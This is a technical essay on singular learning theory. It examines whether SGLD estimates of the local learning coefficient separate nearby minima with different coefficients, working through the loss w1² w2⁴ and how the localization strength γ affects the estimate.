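# Whether SGLD estimates can tell apart nearby points with different local learning coefficients

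## The local learning coefficient and how it changes along a set of minima

The local learning coefficient (LLC) measures how degenerate a neural network's loss is around one setting of its parameters. The parameters are the numerical weights that determine what the network computes, and the loss measures how badly its outputs fit the data. In a large network, many parameter settings fit the data equally well. Singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe developed for statistical models of this kind, studies the shape of the loss around those settings. Its central quantity, the learning coefficient, describes how fast the volume of well-fitting parameter settings shrinks as the required fit gets stricter. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) adapted this quantity to the region around a single parameter setting.

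A lower coefficient means the loss is more degenerate. The parameters can move in more ways with almost no increase in loss, and in that sense the network is simpler. When Lau and colleagues trained an image classifier with higher learning rates, smaller batches or more momentum, the estimated coefficient fell and test accuracy rose. They had to estimate the coefficient because nobody knows its true value for such a network. The estimator starts a noisy sampler, stochastic-gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), at the parameter of interest and records how much the loss rises as the sampler moves around.

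Good parameters usually form a connected set, and the local learning coefficient can differ between nearby points in that set. An SGLD sampler that starts at one point may drift to a more degenerate point nearby, and the estimate may then reflect the coefficient there instead. To tell when this is a risk, we need to know what the coefficient is and how it varies from point to point.

### The volume law

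Write L(w) for the population loss, the expected loss of the network with parameters w on fresh data, and K(w) for the amount by which L(w) exceeds its lowest value. The set of minima consists of all w with K(w) = 0. Pick one minimum w*, draw a ball around it, and let V(e) be the volume of the parameters inside the ball with K(w) < e. (Here e is a small loss tolerance, not Euler's number.) Watanabe showed that as e goes to zero

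V(e) ≈ c e^λ (−log e)^(m−1).

The exponent λ is a positive rational number, the multiplicity m is a positive whole number, and c is a constant. For a small enough ball, λ is the local learning coefficient λ(w*). When m = 1, multiplying the tolerance by a factor a multiplies the volume by a^λ. Lau and colleagues also interpret λ as the number of extra bits needed to specify a parameter after halving an already small tolerance.

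In a regular model, the kind that classical statistics assumes, different parameters give different predictions and the loss curves upward in every direction around its minimum. The region K(w) < e is roughly an ellipsoid whose axes scale as √e. In d dimensions its volume scales as e^(d/2), so λ = d/2 and m = 1. The curvature affects c but not λ.

Degeneracy lowers the exponent. The mildest kind is a free direction, along which the loss does not change. If the minima form a smooth surface of dimension d′ and the loss rises quadratically away from it, only the remaining d − d′ directions count, and λ = (d − d′)/2. Zwiernik (2010), in *An asymptotic approximation of the marginal likelihood for general Markov models*, gives the corresponding formula for the marginal likelihood, which Bayesian statisticians use to measure model complexity. A less mild kind is a direction in which the loss rises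 more slowly than quadratically. For K(w) = w⁴ in one variable, K(w) < e means |w| < e^(1/4), so λ = 1/4, where a regular model would have 1/2. The second derivatives at the minimum do not determine how much lower the exponent is. The essay *You’re Measuring Model Complexity Wrong* illustrates this with pairs of losses whose second derivatives all vanish at the origin but whose coefficients differ.

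### Where the coefficient can change

The local learning coefficient is constant along a smooth surface of minima if the loss grows quadratically away from the surface, so SGLD estimates have no differences to detect there. Whether neural networks have minima like that depends on which loss we consider.

*The critical locus of overparameterized neural networks* (2020) recalls a theorem about the training loss on a fixed data set of n examples with b outputs each. If the network has d parameters and d > n, the set of zero-loss parameters is a smooth surface of dimension d − bn (or empty), after at most an arbitrarily small change to the data. If the loss grows quadratically in every direction perpendicular to this surface, the formula above would give λ = bn/2 at every point on it. However, the LLC is defined for the population loss, whose minima need not form a smooth surface. *Geometry of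 the Loss Landscape in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2021) describes two-layer networks that have h more neurons than the task requires. With unlimited data and suitable smooth activation functions, the global minima form a connected union of flat subspaces, each of dimension at least h. Because the union is connected, some of these subspaces must meet, and the set is not smooth where they do.

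*Geometry and Local Recovery of Global Minima of Two-layer Neural Networks* (2023) studies the branches of such a set. In the overparameterized case, it guarantees that at almost every point of some branches, the branch is separate from the others and the loss rises quadratically away from it. So a typical minimum may well sit on a smooth stretch with a constant coefficient. The exceptional points have zero volume within the branch, but a typical minimum can still lie arbitrarily close to one.

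### Why a ball takes the smallest value

Suppose that a ball contains minima with different coefficients. Which exponent governs its volume?

The smallest exponent in the closed ball determines how fast the volume V(e) shrinks as e goes to 0. Lin (2010) proves this in *Ideal-Theoretic Strategies for Asymptotic Approximation of Marginal Likelihood Integrals*. Each point of the ball has a small neighbourhood with its own exponent, and because the ball is compact, finitely many of these neighbourhoods cover it. V(e) is then, up to smooth weights, a finite sum of terms that each follow their own volume law. The term with the smallest exponent shrinks most slowly, so it eventually dominates the sum. At e = 10⁻⁸, for instance, e^(1/4) is 0.01 while e^(1/2) is 0.0001.

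Enlarging a ball can therefore lower its coefficient or leave it unchanged, but cannot raise it (Hennick and De Baerdemacker, 2025, *Almost Bayesian*). Once a ball around a point is small enough, shrinking it further does not change its coefficient, which then equals the coefficient of the point itself. So if a minimum has a more degenerate neighbour, a ball around the minimum has the minimum's own coefficient only when the ball is too small to reach that neighbour.

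Published definitions differ in how explicitly they limit the size of the neighbourhood. Lau and colleagues' main definition requires a ball on which no parameter has lower loss than w*. Such a ball can be large enough to contain other, more degenerate minima, which would then determine the exponent. *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* (2024) removes this ambiguity by requiring a "sufficiently small neighbourhood", which makes its definition better for comparing nearby points. However, how small is sufficient depends on the point, and a single radius may not work for a whole set of minima.

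Lin shows that a minimum exactly on the boundary of the ball can contribute a higher exponent than it would in the interior, because the boundary excludes part of the low-loss region around it. This matters only when the ball just touches the degenerate point.

### A loss with two values

The smallest useful example has two parameters:

K(w1, w2) = w1² w2⁴.

Lau and colleagues use this loss to illustrate a coefficient of 1/4 at the origin, but its other minima are more instructive. The loss is zero whenever w1 = 0 or w2 = 0, so its minima are the two coordinate axes. In a product of even powers, each factor w^(2k) has exponent 1/(2k). The coefficient λ is the smallest of these exponents, and m is the number of factors that attain it. Near a minimum away from the origin, one of the two factors is nearly constant and drops out.

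| Minimum | Loss nearby | λ | m |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, b), b ≠ 0 | b⁴ w1² | 1/2 | 1 |
| (a, 0), a ≠ 0 | a² w2⁴ | 1/4 | 1 |
| (0, 0) | w1² w2⁴ | 1/4 | 1 |

The origin is thus no more degenerate than the rest of the line w2 = 0. It is where that line meets the less degenerate line w1 = 0. The nearest minimum to (0, b) with the lower coefficient is the origin, at distance b, where b is positive from here on. The loss is zero along the straight path between the two points, which lies on w1 = 0, so the loss itself does not prevent a sampler from moving from (0, b) to the origin.

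The volumes can be worked out exactly if one replaces the ball by a square of half-side r centred on (0, b). What follows is an elementary calculation, not a published result. At a given w2, the condition K < e means |w1| < √e / w2². If r < b, the square does not reach the line w2 = 0. Integrating the width of the low-loss strip over w2 from b − r to b + r gives

V(e) = 4r √e / (b² − r²),

and the exponent is 1/2. If r > b, the square contains a piece of the line w2 = 0. Close to that line the strip fills the whole width of the square, and for small e the integral becomes

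V(e) = 8 √r e^(1/4) − 4r √e / (r² − b²),

whose leading exponent is 1/4. Take b = 0.5 and lower the tolerance from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻⁸. With r = 0.25 the volume falls from 0.053 to 0.00053, a factor of 100. With r = 1 it falls from 0.75 to 0.079, a factor of only 9.4, close to the factor of 10 that an exponent of 1/4 implies. The centre is the same point in both cases.

A disc of radius exactly b, which touches the line w2 = 0 only at the origin, shows the edge effect. Near the origin, the disc contains only points with w2 above roughly w1²/(2b), and the volume there scales as e^(3/10). This exponent lies strictly between the local learning coefficients of the two points.

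The formula for the small square holds only if the low-loss strip fits inside the square at its widest place, which requires e ≤ r² (b − r)⁴. Above that tolerance, the sides of the square cut off part of the strip, and the volume grows more slowly than √e. For a square that reaches halfway to the origin, r = b/2, the condition becomes e ≤ (b/2)⁶, which is about 2.4 × 10⁻⁴ at b = 0.5 and about 1.6 × 10⁻⁸ at b = 0.1. So both the ball and the loss tolerance must be small enough, and the required tolerance drops very quickly as the point approaches the origin.

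### Why the simpler cross would not serve

The function (w1 w2)² has the same set of minima, a cross made up of the two axes. Zwiernik uses this cross to illustrate a singular set and the hyperbola w1 w2 = 1 to illustrate a smooth one. Because the function treats the two axes alike, both factors give the exponent 1/2, and λ is 1/2 at every minimum, including the origin. Only the multiplicity changes, from 1 on the arms of the cross to 2 at the centre. An estimator could therefore give the correct λ at every minimum without distinguishing the centre from the arms, so this function would not be a useful example here.

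Such a test could mislead. On the square with corners at (±1, ±1), the volume for (w1 w2)² is 4√e (1 + ½ log(1/e)). The slope of log V against log e at a finite tolerance is therefore 1/2 − 1/(2 + log(1/e)), which is about 0.41 at e = 10⁻⁴ and 0.45 at e = 10⁻⁸. (This is also a calculation, with natural logarithms.) Someone who saw 0.41 near the centre might conclude that the coefficient had dropped there, but the logarithm accounts for the whole gap from 1/2. For w1² w2⁴, by contrast, the multiplicity is 1 at every minimum and the two coefficients differ by a factor of two.

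### The question

The true coefficient at (0, b) is 1/2 for every b > 0, however small, and 1/4 at b = 0. The two points are therefore always distinguishable by definition, since we can shrink the ball first and then let the tolerance go to zero. An estimate cannot take those limits, so it replaces the hard ball with a Gaussian pull toward the starting point, whose stiffness is the localization strength γ. It measures the geometry at a finite loss scale of about 1/(nβ), where n is the sample size and β is the inverse temperature, which weights the loss against the pull. It also averages over a finite number T of sampler steps of a finite size. *You're Measuring Model Complexity Wrong* stresses that the estimate depends on settings like these, while the true coefficient does not. Its main requirement is that estimates keep the right order, so that a point with a lower coefficient also gets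 a lower estimate. Even this can fail for neighbours on one set of minima, because the estimates at (0, b) and the origin could both be near 1/4.

At what distance b, and with what γ, nβ, step size and chain length, does an estimate started at (0, b) return 1/2 rather than 1/4?

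## The estimator and the conditions under which theory supports it

Nobody can compute the volume V(e) for a network with millions of parameters. Lau and colleagues therefore estimate λ(w*) from a related quantity, the local free energy. Let L_n(w) be the average loss on n training examples (a negative log-likelihood, such as squared error or cross-entropy), φ(w) a prior density over the parameters, and B a ball around w*. The local free energy is

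F_n(B) = −log ∫_B exp(−n L_n(w)) φ(w) dw.

If the ball contains many low-loss parameters, the integral is large and the free energy is low.

### From volumes to free energy

A rough argument connects the free energy to the volume law. If we replace L_n with the population loss L and use a flat prior, parameters whose excess loss K(w) is well above 1/n contribute almost nothing to the integral, because exp(−nK) is tiny, while those with K below 1/n contribute a factor close to 1. Apart from the factor exp(−nL(w*)), the integral is therefore roughly V(1/n), which is about c n^(−λ) (log n)^(m−1) by the volume law. Taking minus the logarithm gives the free energy, in which λ is the coefficient of log n.

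The rigorous version, which Watanabe (2012) restates in *A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion*, uses the actual training loss and a compact (closed and bounded) set of parameters. Lau and colleagues apply it to a ball:

F_n(B) = n L_n(w*) + λ(w*) log n − (m(w*) − 1) log log n + O_P(1).

The last term is a random remainder that stays bounded in probability as n grows. Subtracting nL_n(w*) and dividing by log n gives what Lau and colleagues call the idealized estimator. It is idealized because the integral over the ball is too hard to compute in practice.

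### Watanabe's average

Watanabe found a way to replace the integral with an average, which a sampler can estimate. He weights the loss by an inverse temperature β and defines

F(β) = −log ∫ exp(−nβ L_n(w)) φ(w) dw.

F(0) is zero, and F(1) is the free energy. The derivative of F at β is the average of nL_n(w) over the tempered posterior, the distribution proportional to exp(−nβL_n(w)) φ(w). So the free energy equals the mean of this average over β from 0 to 1. Since the average strictly decreases as β rises, it equals the free energy at exactly one β between 0 and 1. Watanabe proved that this β approaches 1/log n for large n. He called the average at β = 1/log n the widely applicable Bayesian information criterion, or WBIC.

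His main theorem covers β = β₀/log n for any positive constant β₀. With w₀ a minimizer of L and E the average over the tempered posterior, it can be rearranged to

nβ (E[L_n(w)] − L_n(w₀)) = λ + U_n √(λβ/2) + O_P(β),

where U_n is a random variable with mean zero that depends on the training data. The left side is the formula that Lau and colleagues adopt.

The volume law also shows why the average rise in loss gives the exponent λ. If m = 1 and we ignore the randomness of the data, the volume of parameters with excess loss close to t is proportional to t^(λ−1), and the posterior weights them by exp(−nβt). The product is proportional to a gamma density, under which nβt has mean λ.

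The random term shrinks only as 1/√(log n). When the model can represent the true distribution, U_n has variance below 1. For λ = 1/4 and n = 10⁶, the term's standard deviation across data sets is then at most 0.095, compared with the gap of 0.25 between the two learning coefficients of the example loss w1² w2⁴. Watanabe shows that if K is a product of powers w^(2k), the term vanishes when some factor that determines the learning coefficient has an odd k. Near (0, b) that factor is w1², with k = 1, so the term vanishes. At the origin it is w2⁴, with k = 2, so the condition does not guarantee that the term vanishes.

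Averaging also reduces the influence of the multiplicity. *On the overestimation of widely applicable Bayesian information criterion* (2019) points out that the expansion of the expected WBIC lacks the log log n term of the free energy. For the cross-shaped loss (w1 w2)² on the square with corners (±1, ±1), with n = 10⁶ and the population loss in place of the training loss, the idealized estimator gives 0.36 and the average at β = 1/log n gives 0.42. These are calculated values, not published results. The true λ is 1/2, so the average is closer but still too low.

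### The Gaussian prior and the sampler

Watanabe's average runs over a whole parameter set. To make it local, one could confine the sampler to a small ball, but Lau and colleagues judged that too difficult. They use a Gaussian prior centred on w* instead, which gives the localized posterior, proportional to

exp(−nβ L_n(w) − (γ/2)|w − w*|²).

A larger γ here keeps samples closer to w*, but elsewhere in the paper γ denotes the radius of the ball, for which larger means less local. The estimator is

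λ̂(w*) = nβ (E[L_n(w)] − L_n(w*)), with β = 1/log n,

where E is now the average over the localized posterior.

Users of the estimator describe the role of γ in terms of separate minima. For instance, *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (2025) sets γ so that the samples cover the volume of the minimum but exclude other local minima nearby. That description does not fit a connected set of minima well, because no barrier separates them. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025), which proposes a different measure of volume, calls the prior an "ad-hoc localizing term".

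SGLD approximates the average. Starting at w₀ = w*, where the subscript now counts steps, it updates the parameters by

w_(t+1) = w_t − (η/2) [nβ ∇L_B(w_t) + γ(w_t − w*)] + noise.

Here L_B is the loss on a minibatch B of training examples and η is the step size. The noise is Gaussian with variance η in each coordinate. The gradient term pushes the parameters towards lower loss, the γ term pulls them back towards w*, and the noise spreads them out. The estimate replaces E[L_n(w)] with the mean loss over the T steps after burn-in. To save computation, Lau and colleagues reuse the minibatch losses calculated by the sampler.

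In a trained network the population minimum w* is also unknown, so Lau and colleagues substitute the parameters that training found. Watanabe warns against this in singular models. The training loss is lower at its own minimizer than at a population minimum, and n times the gap, though bounded in probability, can be much larger than in a regular model. After multiplication by β, the effect on the estimate shrinks only as 1/log n. Lau and colleagues acknowledge that they use the data twice but saw no adverse effect in their experiments. Watanabe's results imply that the difference between the averages at two temperatures, divided by the difference in 1/β, also converges to λ. This estimate avoids the problem because it needs no baseline loss, but it requires sampling at both temperatures.

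Watanabe assumes that all minima in a set give the same predictions, so the baseline L_n is equal at two exact minima in that set and cancels when one estimate is subtracted from the other. Any difference between the estimates must then come from how probability mass is distributed in the two localized posteriors.

### The assumption about neighbouring minima

To derive the free-energy expansion for a ball, Lau and colleagues add an assumption that is not in their definition of the coefficient. They assume that w* is at least as degenerate as every other minimum P in the ball with the same loss, meaning that λ(P) ≥ λ(w*).

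In his proof, Watanabe shows that parameters whose excess loss stays above n^(−r), for a fixed r below 1/2, have a negligible effect on the average. The average therefore depends on the whole region of nearly minimal loss, including parts far from w*. The smallest exponent in this region determines the result, so the theorem gives λ(w*) only if no other minimum in the parameter set has a lower coefficient.

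For the loss w1² w2⁴, the assumption holds at the origin for a ball of any radius, since the coefficient there is 1/4 and no minimum has a lower one. At (0, b) it holds only for radii below b. A calculation with b = 0.5 and n = 10⁶ again uses a square in place of the ball and the population loss in place of the training loss. Averaging over the square of half-side 0.25 around (0, 0.5) gives 0.50, the coefficient of the point. With half-side 1, the square reaches the line w2 = 0, and the average is 0.24. As n grows, the average for the larger square tends to 1/4.

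There is always a ball small enough for the assumption to hold, but the estimator does not determine how small it must be. *Singular Equilibrium and Selection of Narratives* (2026) proves a related property called lower semicontinuity, which means that if minima converge to a point, their coefficients cannot converge to a value below that point's coefficient.

Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025), in *From Global to Local*, make the assumption part of their definition of the estimator. They require a neighbourhood with compact closure on which w* has the lowest loss and no minimum with the same loss has a lower coefficient. The estimator averages over a posterior confined to that closure. They cite Watanabe's theorem to conclude that, under these conditions and the usual technical ones, the estimator is asymptotically unbiased, meaning that its expected value approaches λ(w*) as n grows.

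One of the technical conditions, relatively finite variance, concerns the data. It requires all minima to give the same predictions and bounds the second moment of the log-likelihood ratio between a minimum and any other parameter by a multiple of the ratio's mean. The condition holds automatically when the model can represent the true distribution, as in tests where a known network generates the labels. Lau and colleagues write that it is unclear how reasonable the condition is for real data.

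### The conjecture about γ

A Gaussian prior gives positive weight to parameters at any distance from its center, so the localized posterior is not supported on a compact set and Watanabe's theorem does not cover it. His proof uses compactness directly, for example to bound the largest loss in the parameter set. Hitchcock and Hoogland use the same Gaussian prior in their experiments and acknowledge that this departs from the theory.

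In an appendix, Lau and colleagues state that a direct extension of Watanabe's proofs gives an expansion for the Gaussian version of the free energy with some coefficient λ̃(w*), and that the localized average has the same leading terms. They conjecture that λ̃(w*) equals λ(w*) "given certain conditions on γ". They offer empirical evidence for this and leave both the proof and the exact conditions to future work.

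The conditions on γ cannot be dropped. If we cut the Gaussian off at some large radius, the parameter set is compact again and Watanabe's theorem applies, but it gives the smallest coefficient anywhere inside the cutoff. A Gaussian factor that stays fixed as n grows cannot change this, because it is positive everywhere and multiplies the weight of each region by a constant. So with γ fixed, the truncated estimator converges to λ(w*) only if w* is among the most degenerate minima inside the cutoff. Lau and colleagues do not explicitly state this consequence of Watanabe's theorem.

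The full Gaussian behaves the same way in the two-parameter example, as another calculation with the population loss shows. Start at (0, b) with γ fixed and integrate the localized posterior over w1. What remains is an integral over w2 of

exp(−γ(w2 − b)²/2) / √(γ + 2nβ w2⁴),

up to a constant factor. Near the starting point, the integrand falls as (nβ)^(−1/2). Near w2 = 0 it stays large on an interval whose width shrinks only as (nβ)^(−1/4). The prior multiplies that second contribution by exp(−γb²/2), which may be very small but does not depend on n. For large enough n, the region near w2 = 0 therefore dominates, and the estimate tends to 1/4 for every b > 0. The true coefficient at each of these points is 1/2, so for this loss the conjecture is false if γ stays fixed while n grows.

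Letting γ grow with n fixes this problem for the loss w1² w2⁴. The estimate converges to the correct coefficient at every minimum if γ grows faster than log n but more slowly than (nβ)^(1/3). Growth faster than log n ensures that the factor exp(−γb²/2) eventually outweighs the advantage of the degenerate region. If γ grows at least as fast as (nβ)^(1/3), the prior holds the samples so close to the origin that the loss barely affects them, and the estimate there no longer tends to 1/4. A general theorem might have conditions of this form, though the upper rate would presumably depend on the loss.

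People have not used the estimator this way so far. In their tests on deep linear networks, Lau and colleagues kept γ at 1.0 while n went from 10⁵ to 10⁶. Their estimates may still be accurate, since a limit does not determine what happens at a particular n, and a small enough factor exp(−γb²/2) can make a degenerate neighbour's contribution negligible at any practical sample size. But the asymptotic theory does not guarantee accuracy for a less degenerate point.

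Hitchcock and Hoogland use results from algebraic geometry to compute local coefficients for deep linear networks, and these differ between minima of the same network. A Gaussian covers the entire parameter space, and over a neighbourhood that large the assumption about neighbours fails at any minimum whose coefficient is above the network's lowest.

In a revision that cites work from 2026, Hitchcock and Hoogland still describe the question as open. They write that their experiments fall outside singular learning theory because the support is not compact, and that a central issue is what determines the "effective support" of a sampling chain, the region it explores in practice. This region depends on the sampler as well as on γ, and the known convergence guarantees for SGLD require assumptions that deep linear networks violate. For an estimate at (0, b), the effective support must not reach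 the line w2 = 0, and no theorem yet gives a γ that ensures this at finite n.

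## Localization strength: when the Gaussian prior keeps a nearby degenerate point out

For the loss w1² w2⁴, we can calculate the effect of γ exactly if we assume that the sampler draws from the localized posterior without error and replace the training loss with the population loss. The estimate at a given starting point (0, b) then depends only on γ and the product nβ. The formulas and values for this loss are calculations, not published results.

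### The estimate in closed form

Write t for nβ. The localized posterior around (0, b) is proportional to

exp(−t w1² w2⁴ − (γ/2) w1² − (γ/2)(w2 − b)²).

At a fixed w2 the exponent is quadratic in w1, so w1 has a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and variance 1/(2t w2⁴ + γ). The average of w1² is this variance. The average of tK at that w2 is therefore

t w2⁴ / (2t w2⁴ + γ).

Integrating over w1, as in the previous section, gives the distribution of w2. Since the integral of exp(−q w1²/2) is √(2π/q), here with q = 2t w2⁴ + γ, its density is proportional to

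(2t w2⁴ + γ)^(−1/2) exp(−γ(w2 − b)²/2).

The loss at the starting point is zero, so the estimator reduces to t times the average of K:

λ̂(0, b) = ½ E[2t w2⁴ / (2t w2⁴ + γ)],

where E averages over the density of w2. Only a one-dimensional integral remains, which a computer evaluates easily.

The fraction inside the average compares the stiffness with which the loss holds w1 near zero, 2t w2⁴, with the stiffness from the prior, γ. If 2t w2⁴ is much larger than γ, the fraction is close to 1 and the estimate is close to 1/2. Since the fraction never exceeds 1, the estimate cannot exceed 1/2 for any γ, and every error at (0, b) is an underestimate.

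When most of the probability lies near w2 = 0, the formula gives 1/4, the coefficient of the line w2 = 0. Substituting w2 = (γ/2t)^(1/4) u turns the fraction into u⁴/(1 + u⁴) and the density into (1 + u⁴)^(−1/2) times the Gaussian factor, which is nearly constant over the narrow region that matters. The derivative of u(1 + u⁴)^(−1/2) is (1 + u⁴)^(−1/2) − 2u⁴(1 + u⁴)^(−3/2), and it integrates to zero over the whole line because u(1 + u⁴)^(−1/2) vanishes at both ends. The average fraction is therefore 1/2, which makes the estimate 1/4.

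### What happens as γ rises

In this example, n = 10⁶ and β = 1/log n, so t is about 72,400, and the chain starts at distance b = 1 from the origin. The table also gives the estimate for a chain that starts at the origin, where the true coefficient is 1/4.

| γ | Prior width 1/√γ | Estimate at (0, 1), true value 0.50 | Estimate at the origin, true value 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
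| 5 | 0.45 | 0.31 | 0.22 |
| 10 | 0.32 | 0.44 | 0.20 |
| 20 | 0.22 | 0.50 | 0.17 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.06 |
| 10³ | 0.032 | 0.50 | below 0.001 |
| 10⁴ | 0.010 | 0.47 | below 0.001 |
| 10⁵ | 0.0032 | 0.30 | below 0.001 |
| 10⁶ | 0.0010 | 0.06 | below 0.001 |

With γ = 1 the estimator cannot distinguish the two points. The line w2 = 0 is only one prior standard deviation from (0, 1), and w1 can vary far more there. Near w2 = 1 the loss confines w1 to a standard deviation of about 0.0026, while near w2 = 0 only the prior confines it, to a standard deviation of about 1. Nearly all the samples therefore fall in a strip about 0.1 wide around w2 = 0, and the estimate reflects the coefficient there.

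A stronger pull leaves less probability in that strip. If the strip holds a share p of the probability, the estimate is roughly ½ − p/4, so the tabulated values correspond to a share of about 75% at γ = 5, 22% at γ = 10 and less than 1% at γ = 20. The share falls abruptly because γ appears in an exponent. Between about γ = 15 and γ = 2,900, the estimate at (0, 1) is within 0.01 of the true value.

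Beyond that range the estimate falls again, although the samples now stay very close to (0, 1). At γ = 10⁵ the prior alone would confine w1 to a standard deviation of 0.0032, about as tightly as the loss does. The prior therefore supplies much of the confinement that the estimator should be measuring from the loss. At γ = 10⁶ the loss has almost no effect on the samples.

The estimates at γ = 5 and γ = 10⁵ are almost equal, 0.31 and 0.30, for opposite reasons. A single run is not enough to tell which fault is present, but a second run at a higher γ could be, because the estimate would rise from its value at γ = 5 and fall from its value at γ = 10⁵. An estimate that stays flat over a wide range of γ is therefore better evidence than an estimate at any one value, though it is not proof, since an even closer degenerate minimum could lie inside the region that the samples explore.

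The values of γ that give the right estimate at (0, 1) give too low an estimate at the origin (last column). At γ = 15 the estimates are 0.49 at (0, 1) and 0.19 at the origin, which is the right order, but the gap is 0.30 instead of the true 0.25. At γ = 100 the gap grows to 0.44. These estimates could be used to tell which point is more degenerate, but not to measure how much the two coefficients differ.

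### The lower limit on γ

The same competition takes place on any set of minima. Let w* be the starting point and P a minimum at distance r whose coefficient is lower by Δλ. Ignoring multiplicities, the volume law gives the region near w* a total weight of about c (nβ)^(−λ(w*)) in the localized posterior. The region near P has a weight of about c_P (nβ)^(−λ(P)) exp(−γr²/2), where the last factor is the penalty from the prior. The ratio of the second weight to the first is

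(c_P/c) (nβ)^Δλ exp(−γr²/2).

The neighbour therefore stays out when

γr²/2 > Δλ log(nβ) + C, with C = log(c_P/c),

and a safety margin is advisable, because at equality the two regions have equal weight. To reduce the neighbour's weight to a hundredth of the starting point's, γr²/2 must be larger by log 100, about 4.6.

In *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026) compare two regions of a posterior in the same way and note that changing the prior in the two regions can delay or prevent the posterior's switch from one to the other. Localization relies on this effect, but as we saw, a fixed γ only delays the switch to the more degenerate region.

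For w1² w2⁴ we can fill in the constant. The ratio of the weights is about

1.48 b² (2tγ)^(1/4) exp(−γb²/2).

With b = 1 and t = 72,400, the ratio equals one at γ ≈ 7.7 and drops to 0.01 at γ ≈ 17. This agrees well with the exact integral, for which the estimate passes 3/8, halfway between the two coefficients, at γ ≈ 7. The ratio also gives how large nβ must be before the line w2 = 0 starts to dominate. This is about 5 million with γ = 10 and about 10¹⁵ with γ = 20, which is far beyond any practical data set.

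In this formula, C includes a factor of γ^(1/4), so it varies slowly with γ. This factor arises because the prior also limits how far the samples can spread along the minima, and the two regions have different amounts of room to spread.

In a large network, the constant C may matter more than the logarithm. Suppose the loss is half as curved near P as near w* in each of 1,000 directions. This adds 500 log 2, or about 347, to C without changing either coefficient, whereas a difference of Δλ = 1 contributes only about 11 at nβ = 72,400. If there are M equally distant neighbours of the same kind, for instance because of symmetries that permute neurons, C increases by a further log M. Nobody knows these constants for a trained network, so one can use the inequality to see how the required γ scales, but not to set its value directly.

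Here r is the shortest distance to the more degenerate set, and the typical distance that samples travel is a poor substitute for it. With a Gaussian prior, samples drift about √(d/γ) in total across d free directions, which can be very large when d is in the millions. But if the degenerate set is a flat subspace, only movement towards it matters, and the prior penalizes that movement by a factor of exp(−γr²/2) regardless of the other coordinates.

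The inequality also determines the size of the neighbourhood the estimate describes, because the estimator excludes neighbours beyond a distance of about √(2(Δλ log(nβ) + C)/γ). This distance increases with Δλ, so for the same γ, a much more degenerate minimum has to be further away to be excluded than a slightly more degenerate one.

### The upper limit on γ

Consider a direction in which the loss rises quadratically with second derivative h, its curvature. The localized posterior is Gaussian in that direction with variance 1/(nβh + γ), and the average of nβ · ½hx² is

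½ · nβh / (nβh + γ).

The direction should contribute 1/2, but it does so only when γ is far below nβh. At γ = nβh, it contributes 1/4. At (0, 1) in the example, the curvature h is 2, which gives the values 0.47, 0.30 and 0.06 in the last rows of the table.

*Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) gives the sum of these contributions as the exact estimate for a quadratic loss and identifies it as half of David MacKay's effective number of well-determined parameters. *Scalable Bayesian Inference in the Era of Deep Learning* (2024) describes this number as a count of the directions in parameter space that the data determine. A direction counts fully if its curvature is well above the threshold γ/(nβ) and hardly at all if its curvature is well below it.

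The harm from a large γ therefore depends on how many directions have small but nonzero curvature. *Rethinking Parameter Counting in Deep Models* (2020) reports that training typically produces a few large curvatures and many near zero, with a gap between them. If the curvatures below the gap were exactly zero, a threshold inside the gap would do no harm, because the curvature of those directions should contribute nothing anyway. But Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024) found in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* that there is often no clear gap to guide the choice of threshold. When they tried to count the curved directions of a small transformer, the count depended heavily on the threshold they chose.

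An excessive γ also changes what the estimate measures. When γ is far above nβh in every direction, the sum becomes

λ̂ ≈ nβ tr(H) / (2γ),

where tr(H), the trace of the Hessian, is the sum of all the curvatures. This is an ordinary measure of sharpness. Lau and colleagues mention the same expression, apart from the factor nβ, when they compare their estimator with older flatness measures that perturb the parameters with Gaussian noise. They object that the true posterior around a singular minimum is not Gaussian, but a strong enough prior makes it nearly so.

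Differences in sharpness can make the estimates differ even when the coefficients are equal. The points (0, 1) and (0, 2) both have the coefficient 1/2, but the curvature at the second is 16 times as large. At γ = 10⁶ the estimates are 0.06 and 0.35, which would wrongly suggest that (0, 1) is much more degenerate. At γ = 100 both estimates are 0.50.

One can check whether γ is too large by comparing the estimates with the trace. Wang and colleagues compared them during training. Their estimated coefficient for the whole model mostly stopped rising after the fourth of five stages, while the trace kept rising. In the limit of large γ the two curves would have been proportional, so the difference suggests that their estimates depended on more than sharpness. The evidence is indirect, since their trace estimates were noisy and their sampling chains were short.

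The prior must be weaker in directions where the loss is flatter than quadratic. If the loss rises as w^(2k), it confines w to a width of about (nβ)^(−1/(2k)). The prior width 1/√γ has to be much larger than that, so γ must be far below (nβ)^(1/k). With nβ = 72,400, this limit is about 72,400 for a quadratic direction but only about 270 for a quartic one. At the origin of w1² w2⁴ the limit is even lower, at the (nβ)^(1/3) from the previous section, or about 42. This explains the last column of the table. A strong prior distorts the estimate most at degenerate points, where it makes an already low coefficient look lower.

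The average in the estimator is at least less sensitive to γ than the free energy is. *Bayesian Effective Dimension from Information Growth* (2025) defines an effective dimension as the information that the data provide about the parameters, divided by log n. It shows that in a Gaussian model with d parameters, a prior whose variance shrinks as n^(−a), with a below 1, lowers this dimension from d to d(1 − a). For a single direction with h = 1, n = 10⁶ and γ = 1,000, the true coefficient is 0.50, but the free energy relative to a normalized Gaussian prior, divided by log n, gives 0.25. The average at β = 1/log n gives 0.49, because it depends on γ only through the ratio γ/(nβh), which is still small.

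### The advice to keep γ between 1 and 10

Lau and colleagues base their advice on γ largely on their experience with deep linear networks. A chain can move to a region where the loss is lower than at w*, which can produce a negative estimate. A larger γ would keep the chain closer to w*, but they warn that too large a γ can "overwhelm the gradient signal" and make the sampler insensitive to the local geometry. When a chain falls to lower loss or diverges numerically, they recommend keeping γ small, between 1.0 and 10.0, then gradually reducing the step size and lengthening the chain until the loss levels off.

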